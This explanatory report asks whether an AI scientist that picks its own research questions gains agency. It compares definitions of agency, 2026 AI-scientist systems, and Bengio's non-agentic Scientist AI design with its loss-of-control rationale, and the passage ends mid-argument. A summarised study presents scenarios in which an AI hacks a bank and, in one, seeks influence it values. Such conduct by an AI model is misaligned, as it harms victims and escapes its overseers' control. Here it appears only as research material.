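# Whether choosing its own research questions makes a capable scientific AI more of an agent

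## The decisions in a research project and the comparison at issue

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out much of a research project by itself. It forms hypotheses, runs experiments, analyses the results and often writes the paper, sometimes over many hours. With most of these systems, a person still decides what to research, though the system can usually come up with questions too. This report is about whether an AI scientist has more agency, the capacity to choose and act in pursuit of goals, when it chooses its own research question. It compares two cases in which the system has the same model, memory, tools and budget. In the first, a person tells it what to find out, and in the second, it chooses for itself.

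The first case already involves some agency under the usual engineering definition. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes an AI agent as a system built on a large language model that has a goal and the tools to pursue it. This description doesn't require the agent to have chosen the goal. Other authors define agency more strictly, and part of the disagreement comes from these different definitions.

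### One project, step by step

Suppose a project is about why some bacteria survive an antibiotic. It starts with only a **research area**, the broad field or kind of problem in which someone looks for questions. Here the area is how bacteria withstand drugs, which includes thousands of unanswered questions.

A **research question** is the specific thing a project sets out to find out. Examples are which genes make a certain hospital strain resistant to antibiotics, and why a few bacteria survive a dose of antibiotic that kills nearly all the others in a genetically identical culture. **Question selection** is the decision about which research question to pursue.

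Suppose the chosen question is why a few cells survive the drug. The next step is a hypothesis, perhaps that the survivors were barely growing when the drug arrived and that the drug mostly harms dividing cells. To test this, somebody could film single cells under a microscope, record how fast each one grows, add the drug and see which live. The analysis requires judgement about whether a cell that stays intact but never divides again counts as a survivor, and about how to treat cells that drift out of view. If slow growth explains only some of the survivors, somebody has to decide whether to run another experiment or stop. Finally, somebody decides what to report, including whether to mention the survivors that slow growth doesn't explain.

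**Execution** is all the work of answering a research question once somebody has set it, including planning, experiments and analysis. A system's **execution capabilities** are how long it can run, what it can remember, which tools it can use, and how much computing power and money it has for that work.

| Decision | In the bacteria project | Case 1: a person chooses the question | Case 2: the system chooses the question |
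|---|---|---|---|
| Research area | How bacteria withstand drugs | Person | Person |
| Research question | Why do a few identical cells survive the dose? | **Person** | **System** |
| Hypothesis | The survivors were growing slowly | System | System |
| Experiment | Film single cells before and after the dose | System | System |
| Analysis | What counts as a survivor, when to stop | System | System |
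| What to report | Both halves of the result, or one | Person | Person |

The two cases deliberately differ in only one row. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions that are easily confused: setting the area, choosing the question, and selecting which outputs to report. If the system in the second case also picked the area or controlled which results anybody saw, a difference in its behaviour might come from that extra freedom and have little to do with choosing the question.

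The row for the hypothesis is easy to misread, because an impressive hypothesis can look like a self-chosen question. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. According to Google DeepMind, it returned five ranked explanations within two days. The first matched the team's own explanation, that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to jump between host species. Co-Scientist formed a strong hypothesis, which most people would call creative work, but it played no part in selecting the question. Penadés supplied the question, and the laboratory evidence came from his team.

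### Four combinations

A system's execution can be weak or strong, and either a person or the system can choose the research question. "Weak" here means that the system can do only a small part of a project, regardless of the value of what it produces.

AlphaFold combines weak execution with a question chosen by people. It predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence and then stops. It is one of the most useful scientific programs because its database covers more than 200 million proteins. But as King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, people define the problem, select the training data and fix the measure of success.

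AI systems that select research questions but are weak at carrying out the research are rarer. An early example is AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to generate mathematical concepts and conjectures. SciMuse, a recent system that proposes research ideas to working scientists, comes close. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that more than a hundred research group leaders of the Max Planck Society have rated how interesting they find over four thousand of its ideas. But people still decide whether to pursue an idea. SciMuse would fully belong in this category if a laboratory committed itself to studying whatever it proposed next.

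*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of strong execution on a question chosen by a human. Its framework turns an ordinary coding agent into a research assistant for mathematics and machine learning. The researcher supplies the question, the tools and data, and any earlier work. The agent asks for clarification and writes a plan. Once the researcher approves the plan, the agent runs one experiment after another. The longest session without human intervention lasted over 20 hours.

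Some AI systems that are strong at execution also choose their own questions. In Fujimura's runs, a coding agent wrote candidate questions, picked one and took the study through to a finished paper. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, imagines whole communities of AI agents that keep making discoveries indefinitely, each building on the system's own earlier ones (*Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, UBC, 2026).

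The dispute is about the two combinations with strong execution. A program that picks a question but can do almost nothing about it has little chance to act on its choice, whatever one thinks of its agency. Current systems execute some kinds of work better than others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which rests on two case studies, reports that agents can do the engineering of AI research but struggle with other critical parts of it. The comparison is therefore still partly hypothetical in some fields.

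### Why scales of autonomy do not settle it

Several authors rank AI scientists on scales of autonomy. King's scale has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At level 3 a system selects and runs experiments within a predefined question. At level 4 it formulates subsidiary questions inside a broad domain that people have set, and at level 5 it can identify important scientific problems itself. King insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. A level 5 system also invents experimental methods and runs extended programmes of research. Moving up the scale therefore changes execution as well as the choice of problem, so the scale alone doesn't settle whether choosing its own questions makes a system more of an agent.

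The same thing happens, more visibly, in the survey by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*. Their level 2 agent receives a goal from a person, takes a finite sequence of actions towards it and hands control back. Their level 3 agent works in an open-ended loop. Formally, its policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I_t\right]$$

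where *I*ₜ is the information the agent expects to gain at step *t* about its current hypotheses, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later gains count for less. The agent's actions can change the set of hypotheses as it goes. The important part is the infinity sign. Between level 2 and level 3 the agent gets more say over what it investigates, and it also loses its stopping point. These are separate changes. A system could choose one question, answer it and stop. A system could also get its question from a person and then run for months. If a level 3 agent seems much more of an agent than a level 2 one, the scale cannot tell us which of the two changes is responsible.

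### The two positions and what depends on them

On one view, choosing questions is the decisive step because it leads to open-ended goals, which no single result completes. A system that has to explain why a few bacteria survived is finished when it has the explanation, but a system whose job includes finding the next good question is never finished, and it needs some standard of its own for what makes a question good.

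In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) defend something close to a premise of this view. They hold that selecting problems differs in kind from solving them, because it requires judgements about significance, tractability and need that are hard to specify formally. In current AI scientists, they argue, people make those judgements before the system starts. In the search for solid battery electrolytes, for example, programs can generate candidate materials for almost any specified property, but people choose whether to aim for conductivity or ease of manufacture. They are concerned with the quality of the science, and do not argue that a system that made such choices would acquire open-ended goals.

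The opposing view is that carrying out a long project already makes a system an agent, and that a question set by a person constrains it very little. The bacteria question leaves open how many cultures to grow, how much computing power to use, and whether to ask another laboratory for its data. A system that runs for weeks makes thousands of such choices, recovers when they go wrong, and may find that more resources help with nearly all of them. On this view, choosing the question as well would make the system only slightly more of an agent.

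The answer affects whether having humans choose the questions makes an otherwise autonomous AI scientist safer. Many people expect humans to keep choosing them. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. Krenn and Champion expect people to go on setting the grand directions and allocating resources even when artificial scientists explore without human input. They also list risks, such as the accidental discovery of an easily reproduced bioweapon. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, wants AI to assist without deciding on its own which directions are worth pursuing, but its reason is practical. Its AutoDiscovery system produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until experts stepped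 in.

Wei and colleagues go further than any of these, writing that the goals a scientist provides guide the agent and also "embed safety, reproducibility, and ethical limits". That is the assumption in dispute. If the first view is right, the assumption is partly right, because a human question keeps a strong system working on a task that ends. If the second view is right, a human question gives people control over the topic but does not reduce the hazards of long execution. Protection would then have to come from limits on tools and money, or from checkpoints where work stops unless a person decides to continue it.

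### How systems of 2026 divide the work

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) say that in *ScientistTwo* the human researcher defines the scientific challenge and the AI finds the way to advance it. ScientistTwo, which comes mostly from Google, begins by listing the limitations of the best existing method. It generates ideas for overcoming them, ranks the ideas by novelty and tries the top ones on a small part of the benchmark. It discards the failures, tunes the promising ideas and tests the successful ones on the full benchmark. It then tests which components of the winning idea matter, drafts a paper, submits the draft to a simulated reviewer and runs further experiments in response to the criticism. Nam and colleagues tried ScientistTwo on 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, and it improved on the published method in 86.

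So the person contributes only the problem at the start, but that is a large contribution. Each problem in the test came with a specification, working code and a published result to beat, which together define success. The system is largely free to choose how to achieve it, including which weakness of the old method to address, and one could argue that picking a weakness is already a small way of choosing a question.

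The AI Scientist has more freedom to choose what it studies. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran it in two modes. In the focused mode, a person supplies a code template that reproduces a simple training run, and the system proposes variations and extensions. In the open-ended mode, the system has no template and writes a proposal with a research problem, a method and an expected outcome, but the user still specifies the subfield of machine learning. Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop, after prompting it with the workshop's theme and selecting the most promising outputs at each stage. One of the three scored above the average acceptance threshold.

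The difference between the two modes cannot be attributed to question selection alone, because execution also changes. The open-ended mode replaces a fixed sequence of at most five experiments with a branching search that uses more computing power.

In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026), an independent researcher, came closer to this comparison by running one system both ways. Ganesan chose fourteen problems for the system, and in three further runs an agent chose the problem. The human-chosen problems produced four results beyond the published record in quantum information, while all three self-chosen problems ended in ties with the existing record. This difference can't be attributed to the choice of problem alone. For the fourteen problems Ganesan, working with an AI coding assistant, also wrote the program that checked the answers, supplied a starting solution and updated the notes between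 sessions so that each session could build on the last. In the three autonomous runs, agents had to write the task materials themselves, though a person had still written the overall goal, which by default asked for an open problem whose best known answer a program could check exactly. The two sets of runs therefore differed in several rows of the table. A tie with the record also measures how well the research went, which could be the same for a system with a great deal of agency and for one with hardly any.

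## What counts as agency, and whether the source of the question matters to it

Whether a system gains agency by choosing its own research question depends partly on what agency means, and computer scientists have never agreed on a definition. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) note this disagreement in *The AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 67 AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) collect seven definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, including two from the 1990s that disagree about where an agent's goals come from. Franklin and Graesser say an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge says agents act to meet their "design objectives", which come from a designer.

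We can see what each definition implies by applying it to two runs of the bacteria project. In the first, a person asks why a few identical cells survive the antibiotic. In the second, the person sets only the research area, and the same system happens to pick the same question. If both runs show the same degree of agency under a definition, the source of the question doesn't matter to agency in that sense.

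### Definitions about how a system pursues a goal

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, don't draw a line between agents and everything else. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish "a goal provided by operators or designers" without concrete instructions on how to do it.
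- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

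Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system does all three once it is given a topic. The user still chooses the topic, so all of the increase in agency comes from the system carrying out more of the work.

Three of the four characteristics barely change between the two runs with the bacteria. The system's actions affect the world just as directly, and it plans about as far ahead. Goal-directedness might even be lower at the start of the second run, because the system has no particular quantifiable objective until it picks a question.

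Underspecification is harder to apply because its wording assumes that people provide the goal. If "goal" means the research question, the definition doesn't cover the second run. If it means good research on how bacteria withstand drugs, then a person provided the goal, and the second run scores higher because the system has to work out more of how to reach it. The broader reading fits better, since somebody set the research area. On that reading, choosing the question is one more decision that people leave open, like choosing the hypothesis or the experiment.

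Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it, and the same degree of control earns a higher score in the physical world than in a simulation. For goal complexity, a system scores 1 if it directly pursues a single aim and 4 if it has to balance and order many subgoals. Generality is the range of roles and tasks in which the system works well.

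Efficacy and generality are the same in both runs, and autonomy may be too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scores seem to depend on how much supervision a system needs while it works. At level 3 a system still relies on a person for "critical determinations", and at level 4 it can do everything by itself in certain circumstances. Choosing the research question sounds like a critical determination, but they give Waymo's self-driving car a 4 even though a passenger tells it where to go. They give AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, a 3, and the human help they mention is with starting and ending games, technical problems and tournament rules.

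The top level of goal complexity is defined partly by the source of goals. A level 5 system can make up its own goals "in an unbounded way" and work out what to do when its instructions are vague. This still doesn't clearly separate the two runs, because picking a question inside a given research area is a bounded choice. The level also depends on what a system can do, and the same system has the same abilities in both runs, whether or not anybody asks it to use them.

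Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe agency as depending on three things, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and it makes no difference that its programmers gave it that preference.

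The system is goal-directed in both runs if it prefers finding the explanation to not finding it. The second run might score slightly higher on affordances, since Bengio and colleagues associate greater affordances with more numerous and more complex choices. Choosing a question also requires some way of ranking questions, which is different from preferring certain outcomes in the world. A system could rank the problem of the surviving bacteria above another and be indifferent to which explanation turns out to be true.

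Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use a measure on which the source of the question can't matter at all. They define agency by three criteria: a system acts on its own beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer can trace the actions back to those internal states. To measure agency, they use empowerment, which is

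$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;O)$$

Here *A* is the system's action, *O* is what it expects to observe afterwards, and *I* is how much information the action carries about the observation. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions. Empowerment therefore measures how much a system could influence what it observes, regardless of its goal. Two runs with the same tools and the same model of the world get the same score, even if a person chose the question for only one of them.

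### Definitions about where the goal comes from

Another tradition makes the source of the goal central. Luck and d'Inverno, in *Agency and Autonomy* (1995), divide things into objects, agents (objects with goals) and autonomous agents (agents with motivations). An agent can adopt a goal from somebody else. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy* (2003), define autonomy in the strict sense as "the ability to generate one's own goals".

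*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts generating and refining goals, rather than just following instructions, as a key aspect of autonomy. It reports that AI systems struggle to start exploring on their own or to pursue self-directed objectives.

On this definition, the system in the first run is an agent that has adopted a person's goal. In the second run the system came up with the question itself, but to be autonomous, *Autonomy* also requires its goals to come from motivations, which the paper describes as "higher order, non-derivative" sources of action. Whether the system is autonomous therefore depends more on its **selection criterion**, the standard by which it prefers one question to another, than on the fact that it chose. If a person tells the system to pick the question whose answer would be most informative, the system derives its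 question from that person's standard, just as it derives an experiment from a question. Ganesan's agent chose its own problems in this way, picking them to fit an overall goal that a person had written.

"Non-derivative" plausibly means that the motivation doesn't serve some further goal. It can't mean that nothing outside the system caused the motivation, because then humans, whose motivations come from evolution and upbringing, wouldn't be autonomous either. A preference for surprising results that a model acquired in training might therefore count as non-derivative, even though nobody intended it.

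*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) uses "autonomous" and "agent" almost the other way round. It calls a system autonomous if it has goals that something else gave it, and an agent if it can also develop new goals while pursuing those. The second run includes a new goal from the start, because the system turns a research area into a specific question. The first run can also qualify if the system starts by asking why some cells survive and then takes up a new aim of its own, even well after the project has begun.

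Autonomy can also mean independence from others, which *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) distinguishes from generating one's own goals. The system is a little more independent in the second run, since it no longer needs a person to give it a question. Wilson and colleagues write that an action on behalf of someone else is not fully autonomous. A system that chooses its own question may still be acting on behalf of the laboratory that set the research area.

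In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026), of the company Wyrde AI, rejects the source of the goal as a test. In this account, a system needs perception, intent, constraints, feedback and some means of weighing what matters to be an agent at all. Its agency is delegated if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation that says what it may do for them and that they can revoke. Otherwise it is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from people. Both runs are therefore delegated as long as the laboratory can withdraw its authorisation.

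| Definition | Does the score change if only the source of the question changes? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Slightly | The person leaves one more decision open |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Probably not | They score abilities and supervision, and the choice is bounded |
| Bengio and colleagues | Slightly, if at all | There is one more choice, but a goal counts whoever set it |
| Wilson and colleagues, by empowerment | No | The possible influence is the same |
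| Luck and colleagues | Yes, if the selection criterion is the system's own | Autonomy means generating goals from one's own motivations |
| *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* | Sometimes | Choosing a question creates a new goal, but execution can do so too |
| Dias Ferreira | No | Somebody can revoke the mandate in both runs |

Only the tradition of Luck and colleagues can treat choosing a question as a difference in kind, and it does so by considering the criterion used to choose it. Anyone who thinks that choosing questions is the decisive step can adopt this tradition's definition, but they then need to show that the system has a selection criterion of its own, because people can let a system choose its questions while still setting the criterion it uses.

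The definitions don't determine which arrangement is safer. A small change in a score could have large effects on behaviour, and a system that is more autonomous in Luck's sense might do nothing harmful.

### Being able to pursue a goal and having one

Some of the disagreement comes from treating the ability to pursue a goal as the same thing as having that goal. A system can have the ability without the goal, just as a locksmith can open every front door on a street but normally has no goal of opening any of them.

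Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to reproduce the distribution of human text isn't goal-directed. But if someone writes a goal into its input and connects it to a program that carries out the actions it produces, the combined system pursues that goal, even though the model itself is unchanged. Further training, such as training on people's ratings of its answers, can also make the model itself goal-directed.

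A system can have the ability to choose a research question without using it. A system that is given a question about surviving bacteria could probably have suggested a dozen others, and letting it choose doesn't make it any better at choosing. If agency is purely an ability, then, the system has the same amount whether the laboratory assigns the question or lets the system choose.

If agency requires having goals, it matters which goals the system has. In both runs it has the goal of explaining why some cells survive. In the second run it also had an earlier goal, to find a good question about how bacteria withstand drugs, and that came from a person. Neither fact tells us whether it has some further goal that nobody gave it, such as collecting as many discoveries as possible. A system could have such a goal while working on a human's question, and it could lack one while choosing its own.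 (Some authors say that a system wants whatever its behaviour reliably brings about, which makes abilities and goals harder to separate.)

A test of how well a system can generate research questions would give the same result whether or not the laboratory normally lets it choose its own. To find out what effect that choice has, researchers have to compare the system's behavior when it chooses its questions and when the laboratory assigns them.

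### The Scientist AI, which answers questions and does nothing else

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that seems to support leaving the choice of research questions to people. They call it Scientist AI, a confusing name because the system is nearly the opposite of the AI scientists discussed so far. Instead of carrying out research as they do, it would only estimate how likely claims are to be true.

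It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to give the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*. Bengio and colleagues describe the calculation in words. In symbols, it is roughly

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D), \qquad P(T\mid D)\propto P(D\mid T)\,2^{-\ell(T)}$$

where *D* is the data, *T* is a theory and ℓ(*T*) is the theory's length in bits. The first part averages the predictions of all the theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. The second part says that a theory is more probable if it fits the data well and is short. An extra 10 bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before it meets any data. In practice there are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network would approximate the result.

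A researcher could give the system the microscope data on the bacteria and ask whether the surviving cells were growing slowly before the drug arrived. The system might answer with a probability of 0.8. It wouldn't order an antibiotic, start another experiment or try to make its answer come true.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect this to be safe. The training objective has one correct probability for each consistent query, so an ideally trained system has no freedom to pick an answer for its effects. It has no preferred outcome in the world, and it keeps no memory between queries, so it can't continue a plan from one to the next. They think removing either goal-directedness or affordances would be enough to prevent most kinds of loss of control, but as a precaution, their system would lack goal-directedness and also have very limited affordances.

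None of these reasons depends on a human having asked the question. A strong AI scientist working on a human's question has tools, money and memory, and it keeps acting until it has a result. It has most of what Bengio and colleagues deliberately leave out of their Scientist AI, so their argument for that design can't show that such a system is safe.

The proposal for Scientist AI describes how someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A program would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers, and include the results in the next query. Carrying out the answers makes the system an agent, even if a person supplies the goal at the beginning.

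A Scientist AI would also help decide what to investigate. After estimating how probable each theory is, it would suggest experiments, favouring those likely to reduce the uncertainty most. Humans would perform them and return the results. Picking an experiment is narrower than picking a research question, but the proposal suggests that a system could do some of the choosing without becoming much of an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that proposes experiments for the information they would yield might propose tampering with the source of that information. They therefore want to exclude such tampering from the experiment's scope and have another instance of the system check for harm.

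The Scientist AI is still a design, and as of 2025 researchers had tried its underlying inference methods only on fairly small theories in particular domains. Because a Scientist AI doesn't execute anything, we can't use it to learn how much a human-chosen question restrains a system that does.

### How people judge an AI that sets its own goal

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to separating the source of the goal from its execution. People in the UK and the US each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank and causes millions of dollars in losses.

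In all three versions, a user named Henry Brown wants money for his political campaign. In the first, he tells the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank, so he sets both the goal and the means. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides that hacking is the best way. In the third, he tells the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, but doesn't ask it for money. The AI infers that money would increase its influence, which it has come to treat as valuable, and decides to hack the bank.

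Participants rated Brown and the AI separately from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the outcome, how much blame each deserved and how well each could foresee what would happen. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each of them. The mean scores were:

| | Person sets goal and means | Person sets only the goal | AI sets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 54 | 56 | 52 |
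| Causality: AI | **62.2** | **79.5** | **78.1** |
| Causality: person | 82.0 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
| Blame: AI | 47.4 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Blame: person | 86.7 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| Foreseeability: AI | 51.9 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Foreseeability: person | 81.0 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Losses likely without the AI | 21.8 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| Losses likely without the person | 24.0 | 41.0 | 48.3 |

(The group sizes add up to 162, although the paper gives 159 as the number of people recruited. A few means also differ slightly between its text and its tables.)

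When the AI could choose the means, people rated it as much more of a cause and Brown as much less of one. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Its causal rating went from 79.5 to 78.1. The p-value was 0.78, so a gap at least this big would be common even if the two versions had the same effect. None of the other ratings differed significantly between these two versions.

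Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see whoever acts knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint as the cause. In the second version, the AI already acts this way because it chooses the crime. This fits the view that a system can have most of the agency that matters even when a human sets its goal, as long as it has enough freedom in how it pursues that goal.

But the non-significant difference doesn't prove that choosing the goal has no effect on the AI's causal rating. From the published mean ratings and standard deviations, I calculate a 95% interval for the change that runs from a drop of about 11 points to a rise of about 8. Letting the AI choose how to pursue the goal raised its rating by about 17 points. Choosing the goal is unlikely to have an effect that large, but an effect half that size is possible.

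The third version also changes more than the source of the goal. Carro and Lagnado say they varied only autonomy, but this AI seeks power as well. One would expect people to judge a power-seeking AI more harshly, but the ratings didn't go up. They were already near 80, so they may not have had much room to rise. There was still some room on the scale, though, since people in a later study gave a causal rating of 92.7 to a human who chose to hack the bank.

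No AI in the other studies carries out a goal that it set itself. The first study used a version much like the middle one, with 50 people, and got similar ratings of 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for the user. In the third, the AI wanted money for its own political campaign and gave the instructions, and the human did the hacking. People considered the human the main cause even when the AI had specified the crime, rating the human 84.4 and the AI 56.3. When the AI asked only for money, the gap grew, with 92.7 for the human and 27.4 for the AI. People therefore don't apply the same rule to humans and AIs.

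The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. When Brown ordered the hacking and the company had ignored a warning from its own security tests, people rated Brown's causality at 85.7, the company's at 77.9 and the AI's at 54.3. Mentioning the company made people hold the user less responsible but hardly changed their view of the AI. The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. When the person had set only the goal, people rated the tool at 78.4 and the language model at 68.7, perhaps because the tool was closer to the theft.

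These stories differ greatly from laboratory research. Robbing a bank is obviously wrong, and most research questions aren't. Readers of a story about a huge theft may care mainly about who decided to steal, and hardly at all about who first wanted money. In research, the choice of question can itself make a project dangerous, for example if a system decides to investigate how to make a virus spread more easily. People might then care much more about who chose the question.

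The participants were also judging responsibility, which isn't the same as agency. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic doesn't reduce the moral responsibility of the people behind it. Ratings like these could help predict how a jury would react to an accident caused by an AI scientist, but they can't show whether the system would have behaved differently if a person had chosen its question.

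## Where choosing a question ends and carrying it out begins

The two runs of the bacteria project differ only in who chooses the research question, so comparing them makes sense only if choosing a question is separate from carrying it out. But carrying out one question seems to involve choosing others. To find out why a few cells survive an antibiotic, a system has to ask questions the laboratory didn't set, such as how fast the cells were growing, whether the drug got into them and whether the film is sharp enough to tell.

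### Research as a series of smaller questions

In *Socratic Epistemology* (2007), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka describes the search for knowledge as questioning, in which a scientist who runs an experiment is putting a question to nature. Genot and Gulz (2016), in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry and Inquiry Learning*, present his model as a game between two players, Inquirer and Nature. Inquirer has a big research question and asks Nature small ones. The small ones are **sub-questions**, which somebody takes up because their answers help to answer another question.

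Inquirer starts with some background assumptions *T*, which leave many states of the world possible. The research question sorts these states into groups, one for each possible answer. Every reply from Nature rules out some states, and the inquiry ends when all the remaining states belong to the same group:

$$S(T\cup\{a_1,\dots,a_n\})\subseteq q_i$$

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the replies so far, *S* is the set of states compatible with the assumptions and the replies, and *q*ᵢ is the set of states in which the *i*th answer is true.

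Suppose, for simplicity, that exactly one of three explanations is right: the surviving bacteria were growing slowly, they pumped the drug out, or their neighbours shielded them from it. Inquirer could start by filming the cells. If the survivors grew as fast as the others, two explanations remain. It could instead start by blocking the pumps and counting the survivors again. Either order can lead to the answer, but one may take a month longer, and the research question doesn't determine which to use. Hintikka compares this to chess, where the rules determine which moves are legal but not which are good.

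No general procedure can make these choices in advance. Genot and Gulz explain that the best choice of questions corresponds to the shortest logical proof of the answer from the assumptions and Nature's replies. In the model's logic, no mechanical method can always detect that a conclusion doesn't follow, and sometimes nothing in the assumptions indicates which question would be useful.

Their example is *Silver Blaze*, the Sherlock Holmes story about a stolen racehorse and its dead trainer. Inspector Gregory checks whether his suspect had a motive, an opportunity, a weapon and a link to the scene, and finds that he had all four. Holmes asks whether the watchdog barked at the thief. It didn't, though it had barked at the suspect earlier that evening, so the thief was probably somebody it knew. The two men have much the same evidence but reach different conclusions because they choose different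 sub-questions. Anyone who carries out a research question has to make choices like these, even if somebody else set the question.

### Four levels of detail

How many choices the system has left depends on how specific the assignment is. A laboratory could assign the bacteria project at any of four levels:

| Level | What a person might assign | What the system still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
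| Area | Find out something important about how bacteria withstand drugs | The research question and everything below it |
| Question | Find out why a few identical cells survive the dose | The hypothesis and how to test it |
| Hypothesis | Find out whether the survivors were growing slowly | How to measure growth, and what counts as slow |
| Protocol | Film the cells for three hours, add the drug, and record which ones divide again within a day | What to do about blurred frames and cells that drift out of view |

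The instruction "Find out something important about resistance" leaves the system to choose the research question. The system has to decide what to study and what "important" means. It could look for the result that would save the most lives or the one that would most surprise microbiologists, and these would probably lead to different projects. A laboratory that asks the system why a few identical cells survive has already made that choice. A system given the vague instruction is therefore choosing its own question, even though a person wrote the instruction.

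Even an assignment phrased as a question may not specify what to measure. In *FirstResearch*, Wang (2026) asked a question-writing system when an AI agent should learn a new skill instead of combining the ones it already has. The system turned this into the question of how much existing skills must overlap before combining them works worse than learning a single new one, and it proposed an experiment that varies the overlap in a simulated grid world.

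At the other extreme, a person can choose so many sub-questions that the executor has almost nothing left to decide. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads an uneducated slave boy through a proof about the diagonal of a square by asking only yes-no questions. This works because Socrates already knows the proof. Genot and Gulz, writing about schools, conclude that teachers can guarantee a particular answer only by taking away most of the pupil's autonomy. In research nobody knows the answer yet, so a person who specifies every step may choose the wrong steps.

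### Deliberating about means and about ends

Philosophers have long argued about a similar boundary. Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, and an orator doesn't deliberate about whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and ask what would bring it about, then what would bring *that* about, until they reach something they can do.

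On this picture, the laboratory supplies the end, which is to explain why some cells survive, and the system deliberates only about means. To explain survival it needs to measure growth, and to measure growth it needs to film the cells, so it books a free microscope. The line between choosing a question and carrying it out would then be the line between ends and means.

The problem with this picture is that it treats the end as fixed and already clear. Metapsychology's review of *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* names Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins among the philosophers who press this objection. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) distinguishes two ways something can serve an end. A cloak serves the end of keeping warm by causing warmth. Other things serve an end because having them counts as achieving it, at least in part. For example, if you want to give a friend a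 good present, the right book is itself a good present.

In the same way, an explanation of why a few identical cells survive might be an important finding about resistance, rather than a cause of one. Choosing to ask why they survive makes the vague end of finding something important about resistance more specific. *Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) treats this as a relation between two ends, different from both applying a rule and finding a means. It is deliberation about ends because it moves from one end to a more definite one.

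A vague end doesn't determine how to make it specific, so something else has to guide the choice. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* defends choosing a specification by how well it fits with the other things a person cares about. If an AI scientist's assignment asks only for an "important" question, the rest of the guidance has to come from the AI's selection criterion.

Choosing a question specifies an end, but carrying it out involves some further specifying of that end as well as finding the means. When the system decides which cells count as survivors, it is deciding what "survive" means, and therefore what it has to explain.

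Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, raises a similar difficulty for modern readings of Aristotle. If working out what counts as the end is part of deliberating about what serves it, "deliberating about the end" seems to have no separate meaning. Cammack takes Aristotle's denial literally, arguing that people can reason about their ends but don't deliberate about them, because deliberation concerns only what is in our power and our ends come from nature. That solution doesn't help with research questions, because laboratories do choose those.

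### The argument that the distinction collapses

These points can be combined into an argument that there is no real difference between choosing a question and executing one:

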